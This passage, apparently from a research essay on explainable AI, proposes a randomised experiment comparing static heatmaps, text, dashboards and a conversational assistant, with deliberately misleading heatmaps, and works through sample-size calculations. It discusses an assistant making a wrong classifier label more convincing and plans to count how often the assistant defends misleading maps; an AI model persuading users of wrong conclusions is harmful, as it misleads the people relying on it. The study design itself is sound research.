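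| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding wrong** | Its flaws helped people notice the error | It misled people into agreeing |
| **Finding right** | It confused people and lowered accuracy | It helped people reach the right answer |

The upper right cell matters most for conversational assistants. The response-to-tool faithfulness that *SimXAI* measured would not protect users there, because an accurate account of the evidence can still make a wrong label more convincing. The X-ray study had no conversation, so participants could not challenge the text and the system could not defend it.

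Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people discuss a deliberately misleading heatmap with an assistant. The loan study included wrong advice, but its explanations came from standard methods applied to the actual model. In the bird study, people saw wrong labels but had no assistant.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The following design is a proposal. It assigns people at random to four groups, all recruited at the same time:

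| Group | What participants receive | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Static explanation | Photograph, label and heatmap | |
| Written text | The same, plus questions and answers on a page | More facts |
| Dashboard | The same facts behind buttons, with tools to hide regions and rerun the classifier | Choice and direct control |
| Conversation | The same facts and tools through an assistant | Questions and answers in natural language |

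Conversations differ from person to person, which makes it hard to give the text group the same facts. One solution is to pair each reader with someone from the conversation group and give the reader a short text edited from the answers their partner received, including the results of any new computations. If the conversation group still learns more, extra facts can't be the reason. The researchers should also record how long everyone spends and which parts of the dashboard people open, without making anyone wait for a timer.

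The experiment needs heatmaps whose soundness the researchers know. They could train one classifier to recognise wolves by the animal and another to recognise them by the snow, then confirm the difference by hiding each region in several ways. Moving the red area produces the misleading maps:

| What the classifier relies on | Sound heatmap | Misleading heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| The animal | Red over the animal | Red over the snow |
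| The snow | Red over the snow | Red over the animal |

A map that highlights the animal is wrong half the time, so participants can't succeed by choosing the most sensible-looking picture. The researchers should not tell the assistant which maps are misleading, but they should let it test the maps by hiding regions of the image. They can then record how often it defends a misleading map, how often it discovers the problem, and what participants believe afterwards. They should tell participants about the altered maps at the end.

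Every participant should see both sound and misleading heatmaps, with photographs drawn at random from a large pool. A week later, they should take a test without help. It would ask them to predict how the classifier responds to new photographs with a region hidden, and to accept or reject labels that are sometimes wrong. For some questions, the right answer should be "cannot tell". Separate questions should measure trust in the heatmap and trust in the classifier.

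If people who read the text did as well as the conversation group, the extra information would be enough to explain the benefit. If dashboard users did as well as the conversation group but readers did not, choice or control would be the more likely cause. If the conversation group understood no more than the readers but trusted misleading maps more, that would suggest persuasion.

### How many people it would take

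The necessary sample depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Let d be that difference in standard deviations. The usual approximation for the number of people per group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 0.05, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. For d = 0.6, the result is 15.7/0.36, or 44 people after rounding up. For d = 0.3, it is 15.7/0.09, or 175. Halving the difference quadruples the required sample size. If scores on a ten-question test have a standard deviation of two questions, these differences are 1.2 and 0.6 questions.

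The design involves three main comparisons, one between each group and the next in the table. Testing each at 0.05 would increase the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the significance level by three replaces 1.96 with 2.39 and increases the sample:

| Difference to detect | Per group, one comparison | Four groups | Per group, three comparisons | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 standard deviations | 44 | 176 | 59 | 236 |
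| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | 700 | 233 | 932 |

It is safer to plan for a difference smaller than the advantage of roughly 0.55 in the income study, which came from comparing chosen questions with a report that presented everything at once. A conversation would probably have a smaller advantage over a short text made from someone else's answers, or over a dashboard with the same tools. With 20 people per group, as in the EMCEE study, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger.

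The study needs fewer people if everyone sees both kinds of heatmap. The researchers can then measure how much better each person does with sound maps than with misleading ones, and compare this gap between groups. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the gap varies as much as a single score does, and the numbers in the table still apply. If different people saw each kind of map, detecting a difference of 0.6 between the groups' gaps would take 88 people in each of eight groups, or 704 in total instead of 176.

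Some participants will not return for the later test. If a fifth drop out, the researchers would have to start with 292 people per group, or 1,168 in all, to finish with 233 per group.
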